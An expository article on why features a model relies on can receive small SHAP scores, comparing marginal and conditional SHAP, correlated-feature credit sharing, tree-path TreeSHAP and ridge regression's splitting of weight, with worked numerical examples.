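# Why features a model relies on can look unimportant under SHAP, and what that means for reading feature importance

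## What SHAP computes and what it means for a model to use a feature

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a method for explaining the output of machine-learning models. It takes one prediction, such as the score a bank's model assigns to a loan applicant, and divides the difference between that prediction and the model's average prediction among the inputs. Each input's share can be positive or negative. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based the method on a rule for dividing joint gains that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953.

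Scientists now use SHAP more than any other explanation method, according to *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025). Many of them average the absolute values of each input's scores over a dataset, rank the inputs and discard those at the bottom. Discarding an input because its score is small assumes that the model can do without it. Whether that is true depends on how SHAP computes the score and on what it means for a model to "use" an input, which can be defined in several ways.

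### The Shapley formula

Here, a model is a function $f$ that takes $d$ numbers $x_1, \dots, x_d$, called features, and returns a single number. For a classifier, that number is a score for one of the classes, but not necessarily a probability. For example, with XGBoost, a library of tree-based models, the SHAP software explains log-odds by default.

Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, illustrate Shapley's rule with a company whose profit depends on which employees turn up for work. To settle one employee's pay, take every possible group of the others, work out how much the profit rises when the employee joins that group, and average the increases. SHAP puts features in the place of employees. A coalition $S$ is a set of features whose values count as known, while the others count as absent. A value function $v(S)$ gives the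 output to expect from the model when only the features in $S$ are known. The SHAP value of feature $i$ is then

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,d\} \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracket holds the change in expected output when feature $i$ joins the coalition $S$. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ when the features are revealed one at a time in random order. With three features, the empty coalition has weight 1/3, each coalition of one other feature has weight 1/6, and the coalition of both others has weight 1/3. With $d$ features, the coalitions of any one size have a total weight of $1/d$. The case where all the other features are known comes closest to measuring what feature $i$ adds to the finished prediction, and in a model with 20 features it makes up one twentieth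 of the average.

The sum for one feature runs over $2^{d-1}$ coalitions, more than half a million when there are 20 features. Software therefore either estimates the sum from a sample of coalitions or uses the structure of one kind of model, such as decision trees.

### An additive model worked by hand

Suppose a credit model has two features, income $x_1$ and savings $x_2$. Both are in standard deviations from the population average, so each has mean zero, and they are statistically independent. The model is

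$$f(x_1, x_2) = 3x_1 + 2x_2.$$

An applicant sits one standard deviation above the average on both. The prediction is 5 and the average prediction is 0. If an absent feature simply takes its population average, which is all that matters in a linear model with independent features, the four coalitions have the values

$$v(\varnothing) = 0, \quad v(\{1\}) = 3, \quad v(\{2\}) = 2, \quad v(\{1,2\}) = 5.$$

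Two features allow two orders of arrival, each with weight one half:

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(3-0) + \tfrac12(5-2) = 3, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(2-0) + \tfrac12(5-3) = 2.$$

The scores match the coefficients. Income adds 3 whether or not the savings are known, so averaging leaves its score at 3. For any linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee give the rule $\phi_j = w_j(x_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j])$, where $w_j$ is the coefficient and $\mathbb{E}[X_j]$ is the feature's average. The scores therefore equal the coefficients only because this applicant is one unit above the mean. At two units above, income would score 6. Even in this simple case, the score depends as much on the applicant's distance from the average as on the model's sensitivity to income.

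### Marginal and conditional SHAP

Independence hid a choice in that calculation. Most models cannot run with an input missing, so something has to stand in for the absent features, and when features are related there are two obvious candidates. Marginal SHAP, or interventional SHAP, draws the absent features from the population without regard to the known ones:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr].$$

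Here $x_S$ stands for the actual values of the known features and $X_{\bar S}$ for random values of the absent ones. Conditional SHAP, or observational SHAP, draws the absent features from their distribution among cases that share the known values:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr].$$

If an applicant has a high income and their savings are treated as absent, conditional SHAP fills in savings from people who earn that much. Marginal SHAP fills in savings from anyone, whatever their income, so it may pair a high income with no savings or produce combinations that never occur. It does preserve the relations among the absent features, because it takes their values from the same person. When features are independent, the two variants agree. Chen, Janizek and colleagues checked this in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* on a linear model with independent features, coefficients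 1, 2 and 3, and all three inputs equal to 1. Both variants returned 1, 2 and 3. When features are correlated, the variants differ because conditional SHAP splits credit among features that carry the same information.

In practice a sample, the background data, takes the place of the population. For marginal SHAP the software goes through the background rows one by one, overwrites the known features with the values of the case under explanation, runs the model on the resulting hybrid, and averages the outputs:

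$$v(S) = \frac{1}{|B|} \sum_{b \in B} f(x_S, b_{\bar S}),$$

where $B$ is the set of background rows. The documentation of SHAP's tree explainer suggests 100 to 1,000 of them. Which rows they are matters as well as how many. Against the whole population, the income of the applicant above scores 3; against a background whose average income is half a standard deviation higher, the same income in the same model scores 1.5.

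Conditional SHAP is much harder to compute. Chen, Covert and colleagues give the example of a person who is 5.879 feet tall. Hardly any row in a dataset will have that exact height, so an average over matching rows may include only a handful of people, or only that person. The usual remedy is to fit another model, either of how the features vary together or of the expected output itself, but that model has its own errors, which are hard to measure.

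The method's history has added to the confusion between the two. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values by the conditional expectation, then assumed independent features to make the computation manageable, which turns the conditional expectation into the marginal one. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued on causal grounds that the marginal expectation was the right quantity from the start, not just an approximation. They reasoned that a program's inputs cause its output, regardless of the causal relations in the outside world. To find out what an input does, one should therefore set it to a value and let the others vary as they normally would, which gives the marginal expectation.

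Chen, Janizek and colleagues took the middle position that the choice between marginal and conditional SHAP depends on what one wants to explain, and they ran a test for each side. In the first, they trained a model on loans from the LendingClub platform and changed hypothetical applicants' highest-scoring features to the average. Predicted risk of default fell much further when they ranked features by marginal SHAP, as expected, because conditional SHAP can give high scores to features that do not affect the model's output. In the second, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 genes out of 1,000, and conditional SHAP's ranking recovered more of the 40. Only the first test is about what the model does, since the second uses the model to study biology.

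Marginal SHAP is the more common variant in practice, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues note. But users of the same library can get different variants without having chosen one. By default, the tree explainer computes marginal SHAP if the user supplies background data. Otherwise, it uses the number of training examples that went down each path of the trees, a method that Chen, Covert and colleagues class with the conditional approaches.

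All of these numbers describe one prediction. For a verdict on the model as a whole, SHAP's *bar plot*, the usual importance chart, gives each feature a bar whose length is its mean absolute SHAP:

$$\bar\phi_i = \mathbb{E}_x\,|\phi_i(x)|,$$

the average size of the feature's SHAP values over a dataset, ignoring sign. Dropping the sign is necessary, because in the credit model the income scores of all applicants average to exactly zero. If both features follow a normal distribution, the bars come out at about 2.4 for income and 1.6 for savings, in the same proportion of 3 to 2 as the coefficients.

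### What the axioms guarantee

The usual argument for Shapley's formula over other ways of sharing credit is a uniqueness theorem. It is the only rule that satisfies four axioms, which *The Explanation Game* (2019), a paper on Shapley-based explanations, sets out along these lines:

- **Efficiency:** the scores add up to the whole amount, $v$ of all features minus $v$ of none. In the credit model, $3 + 2 = 5 - 0$.
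- **Symmetry:** two features that make the same contribution to every coalition receive the same score.
- **Linearity:** if one value function is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- **Null player** (also "dummy"): if $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S)$ for every coalition $S$, then $\phi_i = 0$.

The null-player axiom is the one relevant to small scores. Under it, a feature that never changes the value function scores zero. But a feature that scores zero may still change the value function, as Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) stress in *Null importance*, because the score is an average over coalitions and can be zero even when the numbers being averaged are not.

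The axiom is a condition on $v$, but the user cares about $f$. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) traces several odd results to this mismatch. It causes no problem for unread features under marginal SHAP. If the model never reads feature $i$, replacing its background value with the actual one changes no output, so every bracket in the formula is zero, and so is the score. Conditional SHAP can give an unread feature a nonzero score, because the feature's value can change what one expects of the features the model does read. Janzing and colleagues give an example in which the model returns $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$, but $x_2$ always equals $x_1$. Marginal SHAP gives $x_2$ a score of zero, while conditional SHAP does not.

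Marginal SHAP always gives an unused feature a score of zero, but conditional SHAP can give it a nonzero score. Under either version, a zero score doesn't prove that the model doesn't use the feature.

### What it means to use a feature

So far, "unused" has meant that the model never reads the feature. Raskutti and colleagues compare this meaning with others by asking, for each one, what would make a feature irrelevant. They call such a condition a null.

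In the functional sense, feature $j$ is irrelevant if some function $g$ of the other features does the whole job:

$$f(x) = g(x_{-j}) \quad \text{for all } x,$$

where $x_{-j}$ is the input without its $j$-th entry. If there is no such $g$, the model has a functional dependence on the feature, which is to say that changing the feature alone can change the output. The distribution of the data plays no part in this definition, and a single pair of inputs that differ only in feature $j$ and get different outputs is enough to establish dependence. Raskutti and colleagues also define a local version, in which the feature is irrelevant near one particular input if small changes to it there leave the output alone. The two can differ. A model that looks at savings only when income is low depends on savings, but around a rich applicant it does not react to them.

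Statistical relevance given the other features is a different matter. Here feature $j$ is irrelevant if the outcome $Y$ is independent of it once all the other features are known, in symbols $Y \perp X_j \mid X_{-j}$. No model appears in this condition at all. It says that someone who already has the other features would learn nothing more about the outcome from this one. (The same paper uses "marginal" for a feature that is unrelated to the outcome when taken by itself, which has nothing to do with marginal SHAP.)

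People who build models often want to know something more practical, which is whether accuracy drops without the feature. Let $R^*$ be the lowest expected loss that a given class of models can reach with all the features, and $R^*_{-j}$ the lowest without feature $j$. The feature is irrelevant in this sense if the two are equal. LOCO (leave-one-covariate-out) estimates the difference by removing that feature and refitting the model. This difference depends on the class of models as well as on the data. In one example from Raskutti and colleagues, $x_1$ is uniform between $-1$ and $1$, $x_2$ is its square, and the outcome equals $x_2$. Once $x_1$ is known, $x_2$ adds no information. But removing $x_2$ from a linear model makes its accuracy collapse, because no linear function of $x_1$ can reproduce its square.

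Two identical inputs are enough to pull these meanings apart. Raskutti and colleagues let $X_1$ follow a standard normal distribution, set $X_2 = X_1$, and take the model

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \tfrac12 x_1 + \tfrac12 x_2,$$

with an outcome that the model predicts perfectly. Whoever knows one input learns nothing about the outcome from the other, so neither is statistically relevant given the other. Removing one of them costs no accuracy either, since a refitted linear model can put the full weight of 1 on the input that remains. And yet the model depends on both: $f(0,0) = 0$ while $f(2,0) = 1$, and only $x_1$ has changed. Marginal SHAP sides with the function here. At $x_1 = x_2 = 1$ each input scores one half, although either of them is dispensable.

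One might object that the input $(2, 0)$ can never occur in data where the two features are always equal, and that a dependence which appears only at impossible inputs hardly counts. This disagreement is about which inputs to consider. Under the definition that Bhattacharjee and colleagues use, a feature can be dropped over a specified set of inputs if any two inputs in the set that agree on all the other features get the same output. Over the inputs that occur, $x_1$ can be dropped, because $x_1 = x_2$ in all of them. It cannot be dropped over the extended support, which contains all combinations of individually possible values.

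The right set of inputs depends on the purpose. For compressing a model that will only ever see data like its training data, the inputs that occur may be enough. They are not enough if the two features are readings from two sensors and one of them fails. With both at 2 the output is 2, and with one stuck at 0 it drops to 1. Tampering with one input can cause the same problem, as can a new population in which the two features no longer move together. The model's predictions on the old data could not have revealed this, because a model that used $x_2$ alone would have made identical predictions on every row.

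Raskutti and colleagues prove that the functional and statistical senses agree when the outcome is an exact function of the features, the model is that function, no feature is determined by the others, and some smoothness conditions hold. The statistical sense agrees with the accuracy-based one when the class of models is rich enough to contain the true relationship and the loss is minimized only by predicting the whole distribution of outcomes correctly. Squared loss is minimized by predicting the correct average, so a feature that affects only the spread of the outcome would seem irrelevant under it. Most datasets have noisy outcomes and overlapping features, so it is safer to expect the senses to disagree.

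From here on, "uses", "relies on" and "depends on" all mean that a model depends functionally on a feature. We refer to the other senses by their own names, and we specify whether each statement about SHAP values holds for the marginal or conditional variant.

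## How conditional SHAP shares credit among correlated features

Conditional SHAP can give a small score to a feature the model relies on heavily, because other features carry the same information. Adding another feature to the list being explained can shrink that score without any change to the model.

### Exact copies

Suppose that $d$ features always equal one another, with mean zero, and that the model reads only the first of them:

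$$f(x) = \beta x_1.$$

Before any feature is known, the expected output is 0. Once one of them is known, whichever it is, the values of all the others follow, so $v(S) = \beta x_1$ for every coalition with at least one member. The feature that arrives first in the random order therefore brings the whole amount, and later arrivals add nothing. Every feature has the same chance of arriving first, so under conditional SHAP

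$$\phi_i = \frac{\beta x_1}{d} \quad \text{for every } i = 1, \dots, d.$$

Marginal SHAP gives the full $\beta x_1$ to the first feature and zero to the unread copies.

With $\beta = 3$, ten identical features and an input of 1, each feature scores 0.3. An unrelated feature with a coefficient of 0.5 would score 0.5 at the same distance from its mean and rank above all ten. An analyst who discarded every feature scoring below 0.4 would lose the most influential input in the model. The ten scores still add up to 3, so someone who knew that the columns were copies could recover the full credit by adding the scores. But the usual bar chart does not show which features are copies of each other.

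Sparse data can produce the same arithmetic even when no feature is a copy of another. Sundararajan and Najmi considered estimating the conditional expectation by averaging over the training rows that match the known values. If each of a person's values is unique in the dataset, fixing any one feature leaves only that person's own row. The first feature added again gets all the credit, and all features get the same score, regardless of how the model uses them. Tiny random noise in the data is enough to cause this. Sundararajan and Najmi tried counting rows as matches if they lay within 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations. This made the scores less sensitive to noise, but the scores varied with the width of the window, and the method has no rule for choosing the width.

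### Two features with a known correlation

Most related features are not copies. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ each follow a standard normal distribution, let $r$ be their correlation, and let the model be

$$f(x_1, x_2) = b_1 x_1 + b_2 x_2.$$

For such features, the best guess of one from the other is $r$ times the known value. The coalitions are then worth

$$v(\varnothing) = 0, \quad v(\{1\}) = b_1 x_1 + r b_2 x_1, \quad v(\{2\}) = b_2 x_2 + r b_1 x_2, \quad v(\{1,2\}) = b_1 x_1 + b_2 x_2.$$

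If $x_1$ arrives first, it brings $b_1 x_1 + r b_2 x_1$. If it arrives second, it adds $b_1 x_1 - r b_1 x_2$, because $x_2$ has already given part of it away. The average of the two is

$$\phi_1 = b_1 x_1 + \frac{r\,(b_2 x_1 - b_1 x_2)}{2},$$

a formula that Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues (2021), in *Shapley Residuals*, also give. The first term is the marginal SHAP value. The second is a transfer between the two features, since $\phi_2$ contains the same amount with the opposite sign.

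Take the credit model again, this time with a coefficient of 3 for income and 1 for savings, and let the two have a correlation of 0.9. For an applicant at $(1, 1)$, marginal SHAP gives 3 and 1. Conditional SHAP gives

$$\phi_1 = 3 + \frac{0.9\,(1 - 3)}{2} = 2.1, \qquad \phi_2 = 1 + \frac{0.9\,(3 - 1)}{2} = 1.9.$$

The model is three times as sensitive to income as to savings, yet their SHAP scores are nearly equal. Income's score of 2.1 is the average of two very different contributions, 3.9 when income is added first and 0.3 when it is added second. Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues propose reporting a "residual" next to each SHAP value to measure this kind of spread. With two features, the size of the residual is proportional to the correlation between them.

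Here the stronger feature lost what the weaker one gained. When the coefficients have opposite signs, both bars can shrink. A model that estimates body fat might, for instance, add for weight and subtract for height, and the two go together. Let $b = (1, -1.5)$ and $r = 0.8$. The formula becomes

$$\phi_1 = x_1 + \frac{0.8\,(-1.5x_1 - x_2)}{2} = 0.4\,(x_1 - x_2).$$

The score is zero for everyone with $x_1 = x_2$ and usually small for the rest, because strongly correlated features seldom differ much. The difference $x_1 - x_2$ has variance $2 - 2r = 0.4$, and the average size of a normal variable with mean zero is about 0.8 times its standard deviation, so mean absolute SHAP for $x_1$ is about 0.20, compared with 0.80 under marginal SHAP.

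| Model | Correlation | Feature | Mean absolute SHAP, marginal | Mean absolute SHAP, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3x_1 + x_2$ | 0.9 | $x_1$ | 2.39 | 1.84 |
| | | $x_2$ | 0.80 | 1.56 |
| $x_1 - 1.5x_2$ | 0.8 | $x_1$ | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| | | $x_2$ | 1.20 | 0.57 |

The bar can be arbitrarily close to zero. With $r = 0.99$ and $b = (1, -1.03)$, it is about 0.06 for $x_1$, although raising $x_1$ alone by one unit still raises the output by 1. The small value is defensible because the two effects nearly cancel in such data, so the output hardly varies and there is little credit to share. But the cancellation depends on the features continuing to move together, and the SHAP value does not show how much cancellation there is.

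### Correlation distortion

Statisticians met this problem in a slightly different setting. Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, applied Shapley's rule to the variance of the output instead of to single predictions. The value of a coalition is the share of the variance that its features can explain:

$$v(S) = \operatorname{Var}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S]\bigr).$$

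The conditional expectation inside is the one that conditional SHAP uses. The result is one number per feature for the whole dataset, and it is never negative, because knowing more features never explains less variance. For a linear model with coefficients $\beta$ and jointly normal features, none of which is an exact linear function of the others, Owen and Prieur prove that

$$\phi_j = \frac{1}{d} \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,d\} \setminus \{j\}} \binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1} \frac{\operatorname{Cov}\bigl(X_j,\; \beta_{\bar S}^{\top} X_{\bar S} \mid X_S\bigr)^2}{\operatorname{Var}(X_j \mid X_S)}.$$

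As before, $\bar S$ stands for the absent features, here including $j$. Each term measures how closely feature $j$ varies with the part of the output that the features in $S$ do not explain. The coefficient of feature $j$ enters the formula only as one of several contributions to the covariance, so a feature with a large coefficient can get a small share, and one with a coefficient of zero can get a positive share. For the credit model with coefficients 3 and 1 and a correlation of 0.9, the shares are 8.46 and 6.94, compared with 9 and 1 if the features were independent.

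Owen and Prieur's simplest example is the model $f = x_1$, with a second feature that the model doesn't use. If the correlation is $\rho$ and both variances are 1, the second feature gets $\rho^2/2$ and the first gets $1 - \rho^2/2$. At a correlation of 0.9, the unused feature gets 0.405. They also prove that two features get equal shares whenever each determines the other. In their extreme case, $f = 10^6 x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1$ is always a million times $x_2$. Marginal SHAP would give $x_1$ a trillion times the score of $x_2$. Owen and Prieur find equal shares quite reasonable, because one can write the output as a function of either feature alone.

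Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, find the same behavior misleading. They call it *correlation distortion*: an importance score reflects a feature's correlation with other features as well as how strongly the output depends on it. They introduce the term for LOCO, the loss of accuracy when a feature is removed and the model refitted, and argue that Shapley values have the same fault. Their example is

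$$Y = \beta X_1 + \gamma X_2 + \dots + \gamma X_d + \varepsilon,$$

where every feature has variance 1 and $\varepsilon$ is noise. They ask how important $X_1$ is in four cases, using a variance-based Shapley value equivalent to Owen and Prieur's.

| Case | Coefficients | Features | Variance to be shared | Shapley value of $X_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $\beta \neq 0$, $\gamma = 0$ | independent | $\beta^2$ | $\beta^2$ |
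| 2 | $\beta \neq 0$, $\gamma = 0$ | all identical | $\beta^2$ | $\beta^2/d$ |
| 3 | $\beta = 0$, $\gamma \neq 0$ | independent | $\gamma^2(d-1)$ | $0$ |
| 4 | $\beta = 0$, $\gamma \neq 0$ | all identical | $\gamma^2(d-1)^2$ | $\gamma^2(d-1)^2/d$ |

Case 2 is the earlier example of the $d$ copies. The entry for case 4 differs from the preprint's $\gamma^2 d^2$, which cannot be right because it exceeds the total variance to be shared. When all features are identical, the explainable part of the outcome is $(d-1)\gamma X_1$. Its variance is $\gamma^2(d-1)^2$, which is divided equally among the $d$ features by symmetry. With $\gamma = 1$ and ten features, $X_1$ gets 8.1 out of 81, whereas the preprint's formula would give 100. The argument still holds, because 8.1 is a large score for a feature with a coefficient of zero.

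Some statisticians had presented Shapley values as a remedy for correlation, and Verdinelli and Wasserman criticize several works for this, including *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2017). The argument for the remedy is that LOCO gives zero to both features in an identical pair, while Shapley's rule gives them equal positive shares. Verdinelli and Wasserman agree that the two methods differ in this way, but doubt that Shapley values solve the problem, because each feature's share, $\beta^2/d$, also approaches zero as the number of copies grows. They think a score should be zero if and only if the output does not depend on the feature, and should equal the squared coefficient in a linear model.

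They admit that this standard has a drawback. They want to know the true relation between features and outcome, and when two features are identical, no amount of data can show which one carries the coefficient, so a correlation-free score is impossible to estimate. Someone who only wants to know what a particular fitted model does avoids this problem by running the model on any input, including ones where the two features differ.

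Another approach, which Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2025) propose in *Disentangled Feature Importance*, avoids dividing the credit. They transform the features into independent ones, measure the importance of those, and then translate it back to the original features. Two identical features with coefficients $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ each receive the full $(\beta_1 + \beta_2)^2$ times the variance, so neither looks weak because of the other. The score still can't show which of the two the model uses. By design, it is positive for any feature related to the others, even one the model ignores.

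### The dispute over which variant is right

The credit a feature loses under conditional SHAP goes to the features correlated with it, including ones the model doesn't use. Critics have mostly objected to these gains. Sundararajan and Najmi fitted a sparse linear model of diabetes progression to data on 442 patients with ten features. The model used three features (body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement) and gave the other seven a coefficient of zero. Conditional SHAP still gave those seven nonzero scores. If one of them were a feature that a fair model must ignore, an auditor would wrongly conclude that the model was using it.

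Janzing and colleagues make the same objection and warn against "improving" the SHAP software with better estimates of the conditional expectation. They also tested both variants on linear models, where they took the correct score to be the coefficient times the feature's distance from its average. In one test, they used smartphone motion data and ran 1,000 trials, each predicting one of four randomly chosen features from the other three. Marginal SHAP came closer to the correct scores, but this result was almost guaranteed because their formula for the correct score is also the formula for marginal SHAP in a linear model. The test shows how much the variants differ on real data, but the claim that one of them is right depends on the causal argument.

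Janzing and colleagues had in mind work such as a 2019 paper by Kjersti Aas, Martin Jullum and Anders Løland, who developed ways to estimate the conditional expectation when features are dependent. They started from Lundberg and Lee's definition, which is conditional, so assuming that features are independent is an error to correct. Christopher Frye, Ilya Feige and Colin Rowat, who wrote *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019), are among those who raised a second argument for respecting dependence, which is that marginal SHAP runs the model on combinations of values that cannot occur. Some defenders of data-aware scores have also rewritten the null-player axiom to fit those scores. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) has a version that requires a zero score only if neither the model's output nor the probability density of the data changes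 with the feature. That version allows a feature the model doesn't read to receive credit because it is correlated with others.

In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) call the choice between marginal and conditional SHAP a catch-22. Marginal SHAP depends on the model's behavior on unrealistic inputs, while conditional SHAP depends on which features someone chose to include. In their example of the second problem, a dataset has features A and B, and someone adds C, an exact copy of B. The model's predictions on real data stay the same, but the conditional SHAP scores change, generally including the score for A.

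Their formulas can be applied to the applicant with income and savings both at 1, coefficients of 3 and 1, and a correlation of 0.9. Income adds 3.9 if it arrives before savings and 0.3 if it arrives after. With two features, each order is equally likely, which gives 2.1. If savings appears twice in the list, income comes before both copies only a third of the time:

$$\phi_{\text{income}} = \tfrac13 \times 3.9 + \tfrac23 \times 0.3 = 1.5.$$

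Each savings column scores 1.25, so the total for savings is now 2.5, higher than the score for income. With nine savings columns, the score for income falls to 0.66. The model's coefficient on income is 3 in each case. Real datasets often contain several versions of one measurement, such as a balance at the end of each month, though they seldom contain nine exact copies of a column.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues observed a mild form of this in a large American health survey. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years for 25,535 people from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Then they computed conditional SHAP values with and without body mass index among the features, although the model never received it. When body mass index was included, it was given some of the credit, and the other features became relatively less important. They note that conditional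 SHAP can therefore help reveal when a model reconstructs a removed sensitive feature, such as ethnicity, from other columns, whereas marginal SHAP gives the removed feature zero. They add that a plain analysis of correlations can also find such proxies.

*Asymmetric Shapley values* tries to solve the problem of copies with causal knowledge. Instead of averaging over all orders in which features can be added, it averages only over those in which causes come before their effects. If B is known to cause C and C adds no information, C scores zero and the other scores are the same as they would be without C. However, this can make it harder to tell which features a model uses. If the model in this example uses only C, B still gets all the credit because it is always added first, and C scores zero.

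A more useful proposal for that purpose comes from Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023), in *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value*. They split each contribution in the conditional SHAP formula into two steps. First they set the feature to its actual value while leaving expectations about the other absent features alone. Then they update those expectations. The first step captures what the feature does through the model, and the second captures what it reveals about other features. For the applicant above, the split is:

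| | Through the model | Through other features | Conditional SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1.65 | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Savings | 0.55 | 1.35 | 1.9 |

Most of the credit for savings comes from what savings reveals about income. In the model with coefficients 1 and $-1.5$, $x_1$ scored zero at the input $(1, 1)$ because its direct part of $0.6$ and the $-0.6$ from what it reveals about $x_2$ cancel. The direct part, shown in the first column, is always zero for a feature the model doesn't read. But it understates reliance when a feature has copies. In the example with $d$ identical features, setting $x_1$ makes a difference only if no copy is known yet, so its direct part is only $\beta x_1/d$.

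Michiels and colleagues use the split to argue that the right variant depends on who is asking. In their example, a model returns its first input and ignores the second, which is correlated with it. In court, the inputs are a convict's criminal record and race, and the convict is entitled to an explanation in which race scores zero. In a hospital, the inputs are a high heart rate and obesity, and a patient may want to hear that obesity matters, because losing weight could lower the heart rate. Chen, Janizek and colleagues take a similar view, calling marginal SHAP "true to the model" and conditional SHAP "true to the data". Michiels and colleagues object to the second label because conditional SHAP also depends on the model, including whatever the model got wrong about the data. They also acknowledge a weakness in the hospital example. Conditional SHAP reflects association, so it would give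 obesity the same credit even if losing weight did nothing for the heart rate.

Researchers have not settled on either marginal or conditional SHAP. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still presents the choice as one between being true to the model and being true to the data. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional form standard and leaves the marginal form aside, although Bhattacharjee and colleagues had described marginal SHAP as more common in practice.

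The case for marginal SHAP is much stronger when the question is only whether a model depends on a feature. A nonzero marginal score proves that it does, whereas a conditional score isn't proof either way when features are correlated.

### Where the tree-path version of TreeSHAP falls

TreeSHAP, the fast algorithm for decision trees, comes in two versions, and the older one computes neither variant of SHAP exactly. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) describes how it finds the value of a coalition, $v(S)$. The algorithm works down from the top of the tree, following the branch that fits the case whenever a split uses a known feature. If the feature is absent, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training examples that went that way. $v(S)$ is the weighted average of the leaves it reaches.

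The training examples that reach a split have already passed through the splits above it. The proportion going down each branch therefore reflects the features higher up in the tree, as in conditional SHAP, but not the features further down. So a known feature can affect the guess about an absent one only if the tree splits on the known feature first.

Lundberg and colleagues illustrate their method with a tree that predicts a disease risk of 80 for patients who have both fever and cough and roughly 0 for everyone else. They assume that all four combinations of symptoms are equally common, so fever and cough are independent, and each gets a SHAP value of 30 for a patient with both. Suppose instead that 40% of patients have both symptoms, 40% have neither, 10% have only fever, and 10% have only cough, so the symptoms are correlated. The average predicted risk is then 32. If the tree splits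 on fever first, the three methods give the following values for a patient with both symptoms.

| Method | $v$(fever) | $v$(cough) | Score of fever | Score of cough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP | 40 | 40 | 24 | 24 |
| Conditional SHAP | 64 | 64 | 24 | 24 |
| Tree-path TreeSHAP | 64 | 40 | 36 | 12 |

The two symptoms are interchangeable in both the model and the data, and marginal and conditional SHAP give them equal scores. The tree-path version gives cough half the score that either of those variants does, only because cough comes second in the tree. Splitting on cough first would leave every patient's prediction unchanged but swap the two tree-path scores. Lundberg and colleagues had criticized an earlier method for considering only the order of features found in the tree. Averaging over all orders removes the dependence on tree order when features are independent, but not when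 they are correlated.

Like marginal SHAP, the tree-path version gives a score of zero to features that a tree never splits on, because, as Kumar and colleagues point out, the tree holds no information about them. An unused copy therefore cannot take credit from a feature that the tree does use. Kumar and colleagues still class the algorithm as conditional, but *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) describes TreeSHAP as marginal, citing a 2020 paper by Lundberg and others. Janzing and colleagues had noted in 2019 that SHAP's tree explainer had changed toward the marginal approach. When Sundararajan and Najmi asked Lundberg what distribution the older version assumes for the features, he replied that it was "the distribution generated by the tree".

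## How training spreads a model's reliance over correlated features

Training often spreads a model's reliance over several correlated columns, so each has a small weight. Marginal SHAP does not move credit between correlated features, so it accurately gives each of these columns a small score. Readers can't conclude from these small scores that the information in the columns hardly matters to the model.

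### Ten near-copies in a linear model

Suppose a lender's data include an applicant's bank balance at the end of each of the last ten months, and the ten columns are almost identical. An eleventh feature, years in the current job, is independent of them. All features follow a standard normal distribution, and the fitted model is

$$f(x) = 0.1\,(x_1 + \dots + x_{10}) + 0.3\,x_{11}.$$

Marginal SHAP still scores each feature by its weight times its distance from the mean, regardless of how the features are correlated, so a feature's mean absolute SHAP is about 0.8 times its weight. Each balance gets 0.08 and job tenure gets 0.24, so job tenure's bar on the chart is three times as long as any other.

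The ten balances rise and fall together, however, so they act like a single feature with a weight of 1. Their combined contribution averages about 0.80 and accounts for roughly 92% of the variance of the output. An analyst who deleted every feature scoring below 0.1 would keep job tenure but delete all ten balances.

The score of 0.08 is still right for one column. Raising a single month's balance by one standard deviation raises the output by 0.1, a third of what the same change in job tenure does. That effect is relevant if one column might be corrupted. Whether the model relies on bank balances depends on all ten columns together. Each balance is almost irrelevant given the other nine, in the statistical sense that Raskutti and colleagues define, but that doesn't mean all ten can be removed.

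Adding the bars gives the right total here only because the weights have the same sign. If a model gave two near-copies weights of 1 and $-0.9$, their bars would be 0.80 and 0.72, but their combined contribution would have an average absolute value of only about 0.08. Group scores avoid this problem by adding the signed values for each prediction before averaging the absolute totals.

### How different models treat near-copies

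When columns are exact copies of each other, a model makes the same predictions on real data however a fixed total weight is split among them. Every split therefore fits the data equally well, and the one the model learns depends on the training method.

Ridge regression adds a penalty to the average squared error: a constant $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared weights. A weight of 1 on one column costs $\lambda$, while ten weights of 0.1 cost only $0.1\lambda$, so ridge divides the weight equally among exact copies. If the outcome rises by $\beta$ for each unit of the shared signal, each of $m$ copies gets

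$$w = \frac{1}{m} \cdot \frac{\beta}{1 + \lambda/m}.$$

With $\beta = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, ten copies get 0.099 each, while a separate feature with a true coefficient of 0.33 gets 0.30. These are almost exactly the weights in the lender's model. The shared signal is three times as strong as job tenure in the data, but each column that carries it gets a third of job tenure's weight.

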